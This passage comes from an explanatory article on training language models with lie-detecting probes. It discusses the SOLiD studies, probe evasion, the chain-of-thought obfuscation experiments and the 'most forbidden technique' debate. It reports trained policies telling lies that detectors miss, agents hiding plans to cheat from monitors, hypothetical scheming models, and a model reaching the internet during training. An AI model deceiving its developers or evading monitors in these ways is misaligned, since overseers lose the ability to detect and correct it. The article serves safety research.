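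The paper doesn't report whether the judge's errors were mostly missed lies or mostly false accusations, which matters a lot for a fairly honest policy. GPT-4o judged one DPO policy deceptive 15% of the time. If all nine disagreements were lies that GPT-4o missed, and it missed the same share of every policy's lies, that policy's true rate would be about 19%. If all nine were truthful responses that it called deceptive, the true rate would be about 2%. The largest differences between policies remain under both assumptions, since the most deceptive of the three, with a measured rate of 93%, would still have a true rate above 90%.

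GPT-4o also needs a rule for responses that avoid the question. Its instructions include worked examples, and two of them class such responses as truthful. In one, the assistant declines to help. In the other, a company memo says that final testing of a virtual-reality system found a critical flaw and that the launch is off indefinitely, but the assistant tells an outsider that it can't give details and that the company is still evaluating its latest test results. The claim about evaluating results gives a false impression. A policy could therefore lower its measured deception rate by dodging questions.

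Hollinsworth and colleagues added a third verdict, "ambiguous", for refusals and non-answers. Ambiguous responses don't count as deceptive either, and the new instructions still class the virtual-reality reply as truthful. But dodging probably had little effect on the results. Every response in DolusChat gives a concrete answer, so the preference labels don't favor refusing. The original models also rarely refused when given the same prompts (5.6% of the time for the 8B Llama model and 0.8% for the 70B model).

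Their check of the judge was weaker than the earlier one. One person labelled 50 responses and agreed with GPT-4o on 43 (86%, 95% confidence interval 76–94%). These responses came from DolusChat, whereas Cundy and Gleave had checked responses from trained policies. A trained policy's lies may be harder to judge, since training can favor lies that resemble truthful answers. An important strength of GPT-4o as a judge is that its verdicts never entered the preference labels, so training could produce lies that fooled it, but only by accident.

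### Undetected deception and total deception

The main measure in the second study is the undetected deception rate, which leaves out lies the detector flags. Suppose one policy lies in 14 of every 100 responses and the detector misses every lie. Another policy lies in 80 of every 100 responses, and the detector flags all but 14 of those lies. Both have an undetected deception rate of 14%. A policy that lied every time would have a rate of zero if the detector flagged every lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore read a low rate as a sign that the policy is more honest or that its lies are easier to detect.

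The rate of undetected deception is the right figure for a developer who will keep the detector running after release and block whatever it flags. A developer who wants to know whether training made the model honest needs the total rate, which includes the lies the detector catches. Cundy and Gleave's rates of 8%, 93% and 15% for their three policies are totals. Hollinsworth and colleagues give totals for only a few runs. When they trained models on the models' own responses, the 8B policy lied in 84% of its answers at a detector TPR of 64%, and the 70B policy lied in 78% at a TPR of 60%.

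Detected deception is reportedly low for policies trained at a TPR of 90% or more, so their total deception rate should not be far above the undetected rate. Undetected deception is lower in the largest Llama model than in the smallest, and at least at those TPRs, this probably means the largest model lies less overall.

The undetected rate also depends on the threshold. Hollinsworth and colleagues count a lie as detected only if it scores above 0.999, whatever threshold they used in training. At that threshold, the earlier study's probe on the 8B Llama model catches about 80% of the lies in DolusChat. Another model's probe may catch more or fewer, because probes can spread their scores differently. Two models that lie equally often, in equally recognizable ways, could therefore have different undetected deception rates.

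### What the detector's scores reveal

Cundy and Gleave plotted the detector's scores for 100 responses from each of the three policies, next to its scores for DolusChat's truthful and deceptive responses to the same prompts.

| Policy | Detector's TPR in training | Responses that were lies | Detector scores of the policy's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% | Very similar to those of the truthful responses |
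| GRPO | 57% | 93% | Almost all below the threshold, but many far above the truthful responses |
| DPO | 82% | 15% | Clearly higher than those of the truthful responses |

The second policy's lies scored below the detector's threshold, but the detector still scored them differently from truthful responses. Cundy and Gleave point out that a lower threshold could still catch many of these lies, though it would also produce more false alarms.

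The number of false alarms depends on which policy the developer has. Of 1,000 responses from the deceptive GRPO policy, only about 70 would be truthful, so there could be at most about 70 false alarms. Of 1,000 responses from the DPO policy, about 850 would be truthful, and many of those have high scores. A threshold that flagged a third of the truthful responses would produce about 283 false alarms and catch at most about 150 lies.

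Both policies scored high, but one lied 93% of the time and the other told the truth 85% of the time, so the developer cannot tell from high scores alone which one they have. Somebody has to compare a sample of responses with their prompts. Even 20 responses would be enough to distinguish rates this different.

Hollinsworth and colleagues print one deceptive and one truthful response from policies of several sizes, all trained at a TPR of about 60%. These are the detector's scores for six of the models.

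| Model | Score of the deceptive response | Score of the truthful response |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 0.967 | 0.271 |
| Llama 8B | 0.756 | 0.024 |
| Llama 70B | 0.308 | 0.000 |
| Qwen 0.6B | 0.267 | 0.894 |
| Qwen 8B | 0.644 | 0.017 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.900 | 0.512 |

All six lies go undetected at the threshold of 0.999, but in five of the six models the lie scored higher than the truthful response. A threshold of 0.6 would catch four of the lies and wrongly flag one truthful response. Twelve selected examples are not enough to estimate an error rate, but they fit the pattern in the earlier study.

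Lowering the threshold would not separate some lies from truthful answers. In another example from Hollinsworth and colleagues, an activist asks how plans for a protest are going. According to the context, her personal data have leaked to the company she is protesting against. One 70B policy's answer left out the leak and scored 0.0009, while another's disclosed it and scored 0.0043. Any threshold low enough to catch the lie would also flag the truthful answer.

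A lower threshold is useful as a check only while it isn't used in training, because a policy could learn to score below it too. For this reason, Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping an additional monitor out of the labelling process. A second detector they built could serve as that monitor. It uses features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations down into more interpretable parts. Its AUC on DolusChat was 0.903, compared with 0.993 for the main probe. They report its accuracy only on the dataset's responses, so we don't know whether it would have caught the deceptive policy's lies.

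Evasion is sometimes visible in the text. With a KL coefficient of only 0.001, a deceptive policy's answers all followed one template. At the default of 0.1, the deceptive answers were varied and fluent, so a developer cannot rely on this sign.

### Whose activations to read

Both studies apply the probe to the original model's activations, so the policy cannot lower its score by changing only its own activations. But the policy may represent a lie more clearly while writing it than the original model does while reading it. In that case, the score would not reflect some of the evidence in the policy's activations.

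Hollinsworth and colleagues retrained the probe on the policy's activations instead of the original model's. The undetected deception rates changed no more than they varied between random seeds, so using the original model's activations seems not to have distorted the results. There was also no sign that the policy's own activations made its lies easier to catch. A different probe might still do better, especially one trained on labelled examples of the policy's own lies.

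### Old and new probes after training against toxicity

Wehner and Fritz tested more directly whether probes still work on a model after being used to train it, but they studied toxicity rather than lying. They started from a version of Gemma-3-1B, a small open model from Google, that had no alignment training, because the instruction-tuned version hardly ever gave toxic responses. The prompts asked the model to respond to toxic comments from Civil Comments, a collection of about two million public online comments. A separate text classifier labelled the responses as toxic or non-toxic. They trained each probe on 500 labelled responses, using the model's activations averaged over the whole response.

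Wehner and Fritz tested three sets of probes on the trained model: the training probes, whose scores had guided the training; held-out probes, which were trained on other examples and played no part in the model's training; and retrained probes, which were newly fitted to the trained model's activations. If a model has learned to evade only the training probes, the other two sets should still work. If even the retrained probes fail, a linear probe can no longer easily separate toxic responses from harmless ones.

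They ran this test after DPO and after supervised fine-tuning with a probe penalty added to the loss. The original model gave toxic responses to 22–23% of the test prompts.

| Training | Toxic responses | AUC, training probes | AUC, held-out probes | AUC, retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, labels from the text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, labels from one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
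| DPO, labels from ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Supervised, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Supervised, penalty from one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Supervised, penalty from ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

DPO reduced toxicity with all three kinds of label, and the probes that had supplied labels still worked well afterwards. Probes did worst after DPO with labels from the text classifier, even though that classifier doesn't use activations. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training a model on a probe's labels encourages it to keep the features the probe relies on.

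DPO's loss contains only the probabilities of the responses, however, so it never directly rewards the model for keeping a feature readable. Training on the classifier's labels may simply have removed the most obvious toxicity and left borderline responses that are hard for any probe to rank. The gap could also be due to chance. Wehner and Fritz used one random seed and measured toxicity on 100 prompts, so the difference between 11% and 15% is only four responses. If they also computed the AUCs on those prompts, the retrained probes' scores of 0.770 and 0.926 would be based on 11 and 14 toxic responses, too few to rule out chance.

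In the supervised runs, the model trained on the toxic comments themselves, which raised toxicity to 38% without a penalty and 35% with one. This three-point difference is too small to trust, because a separate run without the penalty ended at 40%, so two runs with the same setting differed by almost as much. Making the penalty 1,000 times heavier did not steadily lower toxicity either. With ten probes taking turns, toxicity stayed between 32% and 37%.

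The penalty also lowered the training probe's AUC, from 0.974 to 0.942 when training used only one probe. A retrained probe reached 0.973. Wehner and Fritz believe the penalty mostly lowered all the scores together and left their order intact.

Such a shift can disable a monitor without changing its AUC. Suppose a probe gives two toxic responses scores of 0.9 and 0.8 and two harmless ones scores of 0.3 and 0.2, and the threshold is 0.5. If training lowers these scores to 0.4, 0.35, 0.1 and 0.05, the AUC is still 1, but the probe no longer flags anything. A developer could wrongly conclude from the AUC alone that the monitor still worked, or from the lack of flags alone that the toxicity was gone. The deceptive GRPO policy in Cundy and Gleave's study would pose a similar problem, because its lies scored below the threshold but often above truthful responses.

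Even without the noise, these results would be weak evidence about lying. Toxicity is visible in the text, so after training Wehner and Fritz could get new labels from a classifier and fit new probes to them. A lie can read exactly like a true statement, and labelling new examples may require the experts whose time the detector was supposed to save. The incentive to evade was also weaker than in SOLiD, where the labels favor an undetected lie over the truth. In the DPO runs with probes, the probes alone decided the labels, so no labeller preferred toxic responses that the probes missed.

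Wehner and Fritz acknowledge that toxicity is easy to detect from text and call for tests on deception. They also say they can't tell whether DPO removed the toxic reasoning or only stopped it from appearing in the output.

### Probes that change during training

A probe penalty led to much stronger evasion in *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* (2026). The researchers fine-tuned models that did not tend to refuse harmful requests, using a probe for harmful content as the training signal and a KL penalty to limit other changes.

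When the probe stayed fixed, the models remained useful but most of their responses were still harmful. Training had moved their activations across the probe's boundary, although harmfulness was still linearly readable from them. This is the same shift as in the numerical example above, and it was large enough to make the probe ineffective.

The researchers also tried refitting the probe throughout training, either from its previous weights or from scratch at every step. Harmful responses then fell substantially, with a modest loss of usefulness. After training, a newly fitted probe could still separate harmful activations from harmless ones at every layer.

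Comparing an old probe with a new one can therefore expose evasion. If the new probe detects bad responses that the old one misses, training has probably weakened the old probe more than it has improved the model. Labels are again the difficulty for lying, because refitting a probe throughout training would require a steady supply of correctly labelled lies from the latest policy. SOLiD already prevents the simplest version of this evasion because its probe reads the original model.

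The models trained with updated probes rarely refused outright. Instead, they interpreted harmful requests as innocent ones or changed the subject. That is a reasonable way to handle a harmful request, but it would be a bad way to answer a question about a safety problem. Omission is one of the four types of lie in DolusChat, and several of its deceptive responses answer a question about problems with unrelated good news.

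### Lies that a reader can check

Since DolusChat defines honesty by agreement with the context, GPT-4o can find a lie by comparing the response with the prompt. A developer could therefore use GPT-4o as the lie detector instead of the probe. The probe may well be more accurate on the dataset itself. At a TPR of 91% and an FPR of 1%, it classifies 95% of DolusChat's responses correctly, while GPT-4o agreed with human labels on 86–91% of the responses in the two checks. But GPT-4o recognized the deceptive GRPO policy's lies, and the probe missed almost all of them.

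Hollinsworth and colleagues did not test language models as detectors. They acknowledge that probes should have a larger advantage over text-reading monitors when the deception depends on information outside the conversation, such as when a model denies knowing something it learned in training. Neither SOLiD study includes such lies. Studying them would require a different measure of success, because GPT-4o could not check the response against the context.

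The test prompts also came from the same dataset as the training prompts, which Cundy and Gleave describe as an idealized setting. A low deception rate on these prompts is weak evidence of how the policy would behave in other kinds of conversation.

### Honesty that requires disclosure

To be honest in DolusChat, an assistant must volunteer sensitive information as well as avoid false statements. Cundy and Gleave instructed the models that generated the dataset to write user questions that relate to the hidden fact without asking for it directly, and truthful responses that reveal it.

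Under the instructions, privacy is irrelevant, but the user should be an owner or custodian of the system, and the writers should try to avoid having outsiders ask for confidential information. Some prompts involve outsiders anyway. In one of Hollinsworth and colleagues' examples, a journalist asks about a sustainability program for clinics, and the policy reveals that only 30% of the clinics have fully adopted it. This is honest by DolusChat's standard, but the organization that runs the program might call it a leak. A model that declined to comment would protect the confidential information without misleading anyone, but it would not be giving the response that DolusChat presents as truthful.

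Every DolusChat prompt contains a sensitive fact, so a policy could do well by finding and reporting the bad news in its instructions. The smallest Qwen policy, with 0.6 billion parameters, seems to have learned something like this. Nearly all its responses began with "Unfortunately" and then announced a disclosure. Hollinsworth and colleagues describe this as a stylistic shortcut that earns high rewards regardless of content.

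GPT-4o rated batches of responses from 0 to 1 for how templated and odd they were. The smallest Llama model scored 0.25 and the smallest Qwen model scored 0.30. Scores tended to fall with model size, especially for Llama, and did not rise consistently with the detector's TPR. So the larger models' honesty does not seem to depend on an obvious formula, but they could still have learned a habit of confessing in varied language. A good test would use prompts with nothing to confess, where a policy with only that habit might invent a problem.

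### Policies that have not found a lie that pays

A policy can also be honest on every test prompt because it never came across a lie during training that earns more reward than the truth. Cundy and Gleave explain their honest policies at a TPR of about 90% this way. Testing a policy's responses can't distinguish this case from one in which no lie would earn more than the truth.

The reward model can help tell them apart. If it tends to score missed lies above honest responses, a tendency Hollinsworth and colleagues measured with their deception preference AUC, training still gives the policy an incentive to lie, even if the policy is honest now. A developer could also sample several hundred responses to each prompt from the finished policy, rank them with the reward model, and have people check the highest-ranked ones. If those were lies more often than the policy's typical responses, further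 training would probably make the policy less honest.

A reassuring result would apply only to the reward model tested, because a new one trained on more labels could learn to give high scores to lies that the first one did not identify.

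## The case for and against training on lie detectors

Many people who work on AI safety think developers should never train on a lie detector, however accurate it is. Their reason is Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. The share of responses that a detector flags is a useful measure of lying until training rewards a model for lowering it. The model can then earn the reward either by lying less or by telling lies that the detector misses.

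### The objection

The best-known version of the argument against such training comes from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025). Developers may use a technique such as a probe to study how a model produces its output, but Mowshowitz argues that they should train only on the output, because training on the technique teaches the model to defeat it and developers then lose their way of detecting misbehavior. He also quotes a more cautious 2022 statement by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, that optimizing against a detector of bad thoughts partly produces better thoughts and partly produces bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

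A numerical example shows how much evidence a developer could lose by training on a lie detector. Suppose a model is either always honest or always lying, with equal probability, and the detector flags 1% of truthful responses and 57% of lies. The model passes a test if the detector flags none of 20 sampled responses. An honest model would pass 82% of the time and a lying one about once in 20 million times, so a developer who sees a pass can be almost certain that the model is honest. Now suppose training has taught the lying model to get 98% of its lies past the detector. It would pass 67% of the time, and a pass would lower the probability that the model is lying only from 50% to 45%.

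Mowshowitz's main evidence is an experiment that OpenAI published in March 2025 on chains of thought, the reasoning that some models write out before they answer. The researchers trained agents on programming tasks that the agents could pass by cheating. A second language model monitored the agents' reasoning, and the reward fell if the reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. Early in training, this produced more capable agents that cheated no more than agents trained without the monitor. Later, the agents kept cheating but stopped writing down their plans, so the monitor no longer caught them.

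Mowshowitz explains this order by difficulty. Fooling the monitor earns the most reward, but it is harder to learn than not cheating, so a model first learns not to cheat and learns to evade the monitor only under more pressure. If he is right, training may have ended before some of the honest policies in the SOLiD experiments became deceptive. Cundy and Gleave's GRPO runs ended after 150,000 sampled answers, and neither SOLiD study shows what a run ten times as long would produce.

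His rule also covers indirect uses of a detector. He quotes a joke in which Frog stops the training gradient from reaching the chain of thought, and Toad points out that there is still selection pressure. SOLiD uses its detector indirectly, to influence only the labels, and one of its results supports Toad's point. When the detector had a true positive rate of 57%, the policy trained on those labels still learned to evade it.

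But indirect pressure can be weak or strong. If a developer trains ten models and releases the one with the fewest flags, it is at most ten times as likely to release an evasive model as it would be without this selection. SOLiD applies much more pressure, because the detector can influence tens of thousands of labels. A complete ban would treat both cases alike and leave developers with a detector whose warnings they couldn't act on. Mowshowitz describes the optimization pressure available from a detector as precious and tells developers to use it wisely, which seems to allow limited use.

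Training can damage a detector even when it doesn't reward evasion. *Inverting the Most Forbidden Technique* describes a small learning project that trained Llama 3.1 8B to make its lies easier for a probe to detect. The probe got better at detecting new examples of the kind of lie used in training, but worse at detecting lies that other prompts elicited. Training fewer parameters reduced this damage but did not eliminate it. This was one amateur experiment on one model, but it suggests that developers should retest a detector after any training that involves it, including training meant to make lies easier to detect.

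### The reply from the SOLiD researchers

Cundy and Gleave concede that applying optimization pressure to a monitoring measure generally seems unwise. They dispute only that the model must learn to evade the detector. Some of their policies became honest and others evaded it, depending on the detector's accuracy, the amount of exploration and the strength of the KL penalty, all of which a developer controls.

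They also argue that labelling exposes the detector less than a direct penalty does. But Hollinsworth and colleagues cite related work that found a direct penalty can also avoid obfuscation under the right conditions. Neither SOLiD study compared the two methods on the same model and data, so the claim that labelling is safer rests mostly on reasoning.

The third part of the reply is about cost. In his talk, Cundy estimates that checking one long transcript from a coding agent for deception could cost thousands of dollars. He and Gleave expect developers to adopt something like SOLiD to save money, and they would rather discuss its risks in public than leave the subject to a few companies. This is a good reason to study the method but a much weaker reason to use it, since developers can be under pressure to do unsafe things.

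A stronger argument for training with a detector is that ordinary preference training is not neutral either, since without a detector the labels in these experiments would favor lying. A developer who follows Mowshowitz's rule keeps a detector that still works, but may use it to discover that training has produced a model that lies. The developer then has to change the training, so the detector's warning influences the next model after all. A developer who can get enough random expert checks avoids this problem and has little reason to risk the detector by training on it.

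### Whether training on internals is different from training on behavior

*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, a forum post by an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, challenges the assumption behind the ban. All training optimizes an imperfect measure of what developers want. Most people accept this when the measure is based on the model's behavior, and the post argues that only experiments can show whether basing it on internal activity is different.

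Commenters on the post reply that a developer who trains on behavior can still inspect the chain of thought, and one who trains on the chain of thought can still inspect the activations. If the developer trains on the activations and the bad behavior disappears, it may now be hidden in the activations, with no deeper level left to inspect. The post's author answers that interpretability includes many tools, and training might break only some of them. For example, it might break linear probes but not nonlinear ones, or a probe for one concept but not those for others.

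Output and reasoning are also harder to separate than Mowshowitz's rule implies. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that training against a monitor that sees only outputs can still produce misleading reasoning. A model that learns to write safe-looking outputs may generalize and write safe-looking reasoning too. Because each word depends on the words before it, safe-looking reasoning can also make a safe output more likely, so training reinforces both. Keeping a monitor out of the reward therefore reduces the training pressure to evade it, but does not guarantee that it will keep working.

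The Google DeepMind researcher also argues that training tends to find the easiest change that earns the reward. The detector therefore has to be very robust if defeating it is the only way to do well, but if honest behavior does equally well, it only has to be harder to defeat than honesty is to learn. SOLiD falls between these cases, because honesty is easier to learn when most lies get caught, but an undetected lie still earns more. Labellers who liked truthful and deceptive answers equally would remove that advantage, making the same detector much safer to use.

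Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* makes the most optimistic case for training on detectors. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion. It accepts that naive training against a probe fails, but says that simple changes have held up in its tests. It says that a hallucination probe on a frozen copy of the model kept working as a source of rewards through billions of tokens of reinforcement learning, and could still detect hallucinations in the trained model's own activations. *goodfire and training on interpretability* calls the approach an instance of the forbidden technique and expects the training pressure to degrade the tools eventually. Even if the approach works for hallucinations, that would be weak evidence that it works for lying.

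### What developers should do

Cundy and Gleave recommend a detector that catches more than 90% of lies on relevant data, an off-policy algorithm such as DPO, strong regularization towards a trusted and honest reference model, and an additional monitor that isn't used for labelling.

A KL penalty can partly make up for a mediocre detector. When Cundy and Gleave used a detector that caught about 70% of lies, GRPO policies trained with a KL coefficient below 0.05 told undetected lies in roughly 90% of their responses. Deception fell towards zero as the coefficient increased. But the penalty helps only if the reference model is honest, because it keeps the policy close to that model even when the model is deceptive.

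A strong KL penalty restricts what the policy can learn, and sensitive detectors and fixed pairs have drawbacks too. Cundy and Gleave doubt that their penalty would be practical for the most advanced models, because developers of reasoning models use increasingly low KL coefficients. Developers control these conditions, but competition gives them reasons to relax each one.

The labelling step may become less important. Hollinsworth and colleagues note that preference learning now makes up a smaller part of training, because developers increasingly use rewards that a program can verify, such as whether code passes its tests. Such training has no preference labels for a detector to influence. A developer who still wanted to penalize lies might use a direct penalty, which gives the model more opportunity to learn to evade the detector.

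Adding another monitor is the least demanding recommendation, but it has to catch lies that the training detector misses. A second linear probe trained on the same layer and examples will probably miss many of the same lies. Goodfire proposes using one set of interpretability techniques for training and another for testing. One commenter on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* suspects that this is harder when the policy is trained with reinforcement learning. Differentiating through a probe may break only that probe, whereas a policy that learns by trial and error may find behavior that gets past many probes at once. A judge that reads the text, as GPT-4o did in the SOLiD experiments, does not depend on probes.

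A held-out monitor also loses its value if developers keep retraining until a model passes. Suppose 99% of the models a training recipe produces are deceptive, and the monitor catches 90% of deceptive models and passes every honest one. Out of 1,000 models, 99 deceptive ones and 10 honest ones would pass, so a developer who kept retraining until one passed would end up with a deceptive model 91% of the time. Repeated failures are strong evidence against the recipe, so the developer should change the detector, the labels or the penalty instead of trying another random seed.

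### A model with aims of its own

In all these experiments, policies lied because lying earned reward. Some researchers worry more about a scheming model, which deceives its developers to protect its own aims. None of the experiments trained such a model, so the worry and the replies to it are still untested arguments.

A scheming model could be mistaken for an honest reference model, because developers judge honesty by testing, and a schemer that recognized the tests could answer them truthfully. The KL penalty would then preserve whatever dispositions the tests had missed, and a stronger penalty would preserve them better.

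A scheming model could also tell lies unlike those in the detector's training data. Most of the SOLiD detectors learned from lies that contradict the prompt, but a schemer's important lies might be about its own intentions, which aren't in the prompt and which labellers can't look up. If it told the truth whenever experts were likely to be checking, the developer would have no examples of its real lies to train a better detector on. The detectors in the second SOLiD study missed most of the lies that Llama models told without being instructed to, even though nobody had given those models a reason to hide them.

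Limited exploration may be the most fragile protection. An ordinary policy finds an undetected lie by chance. If it wrote a certain kind of lie once in 100,000 answers, Cundy and Gleave's GRPO runs would contain one or two examples, too few to have much effect. But a schemer that could work out what the detector was likely to miss could write such lies deliberately, and training would reinforce them. DPO offers some protection because the model does not choose what it trains on, but a schemer might still learn to reproduce the approved answers without changing its aims.

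Removing detectors from training would not solve this problem. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic whom Mowshowitz quotes, warns that a sufficiently capable deceptive model could keep its deception out of its chain of thought even if nobody had trained on the chain of thought. Nora Ammann similarly argues in the same article that models could work out from context that they are in training and hide their plans without direct pressure to do so. If they are right, Mowshowitz's rule preserves a detector's value against models that do not yet understand how developers monitor them, and this benefit would shrink as models become more capable.

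But training with a detector could also prevent such aims from forming. Hollinsworth and colleagues present their method as a way to catch deception before training reinforces it. They also cite a finding that reinforcement learning in environments where models could cheat led to wider misalignment, including unintended goals. If rewarding small deceptions can produce a model with worse aims, removing those rewards early, while the model is still too weak to plan around the detector, might leave it with no such aims to protect later.

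This argument holds only if the detector is accurate from the start. If early training with a weak detector rewards undetected lies, it could teach the model the habit of lying it was supposed to prevent, and how to evade detection as well. A developer who starts with a poor detector and improves it later may be training a model that has already learned to evade the first one. Researchers could test part of the argument without a model that actually schemes. They could train one group of models with a good detector from the beginning and another group with it only after they had learned to deceive, then give both groups new opportunities to lie that the detector does not cover.

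### What laboratories do

AI companies have publicly distinguished between monitoring a model during training and rewarding it based on what the monitor finds. After experiments in 2025, OpenAI recommended against strong optimization pressure on chains of thought and adopted a policy of not grading them directly. It later discovered that automated graders had accidentally read the chain of thought in some reinforcement-learning runs for models it had already released. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis, which presented evidence that the mistake had not made the models harder to monitor. The episode shows that a company can break its own rule without noticing, because a large training process has many places where information from a monitor can reach the reward.

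OpenAI also uses activation probes during training, as the first layer of a system that monitors all its frontier reinforcement-learning runs, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* (2026). Other models then review the reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can read the full transcript before the system alerts a person. In September 2026, the system flagged a model that had reached the live internet within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

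Business Today describes these probes as alarms and mentions no role for them in the reward. They can still influence training indirectly, because people may stop a run or repair an environment after an alert. In 2025, OpenAI's researchers wrote that fixing only the problems a monitor finds might push models towards problems it cannot find, though they had seen no evidence of this. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company now evaluates during training how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behavior. Such measurements could show whether the indirect pressure is having an effect.

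There is less evidence about other companies. Mowshowitz quotes Jeffrey Ladish, who works on AI safety, as saying that Anthropic has also said it avoids strong pressure on chains of thought. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, a Google DeepMind employee supports research on training with internals but does not expect companies to use it for their most advanced models soon, because changing their training systems would be difficult. A commenter disagrees and estimates that the engineering would take a few days. If the commenter is right, company policy is the only obstacle. None of these statements describes a company using a lie detector's score to label or reward a commercial model's responses.

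Outside assessors may soon provide better evidence. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (2026) reports that OpenAI will give Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire access to internal models and systems. Goodfire, which argues for training on internals, will analyze models during training runs. Apollo, which studies deceptive behavior in AI systems, will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes the claims Apollo will test, including that training did not give models an incentive to subvert safeguards and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind any subversion. A similar test for lying would be hard for SOLiD to pass even if the trained policy were honest, because the incentive to lie remains.
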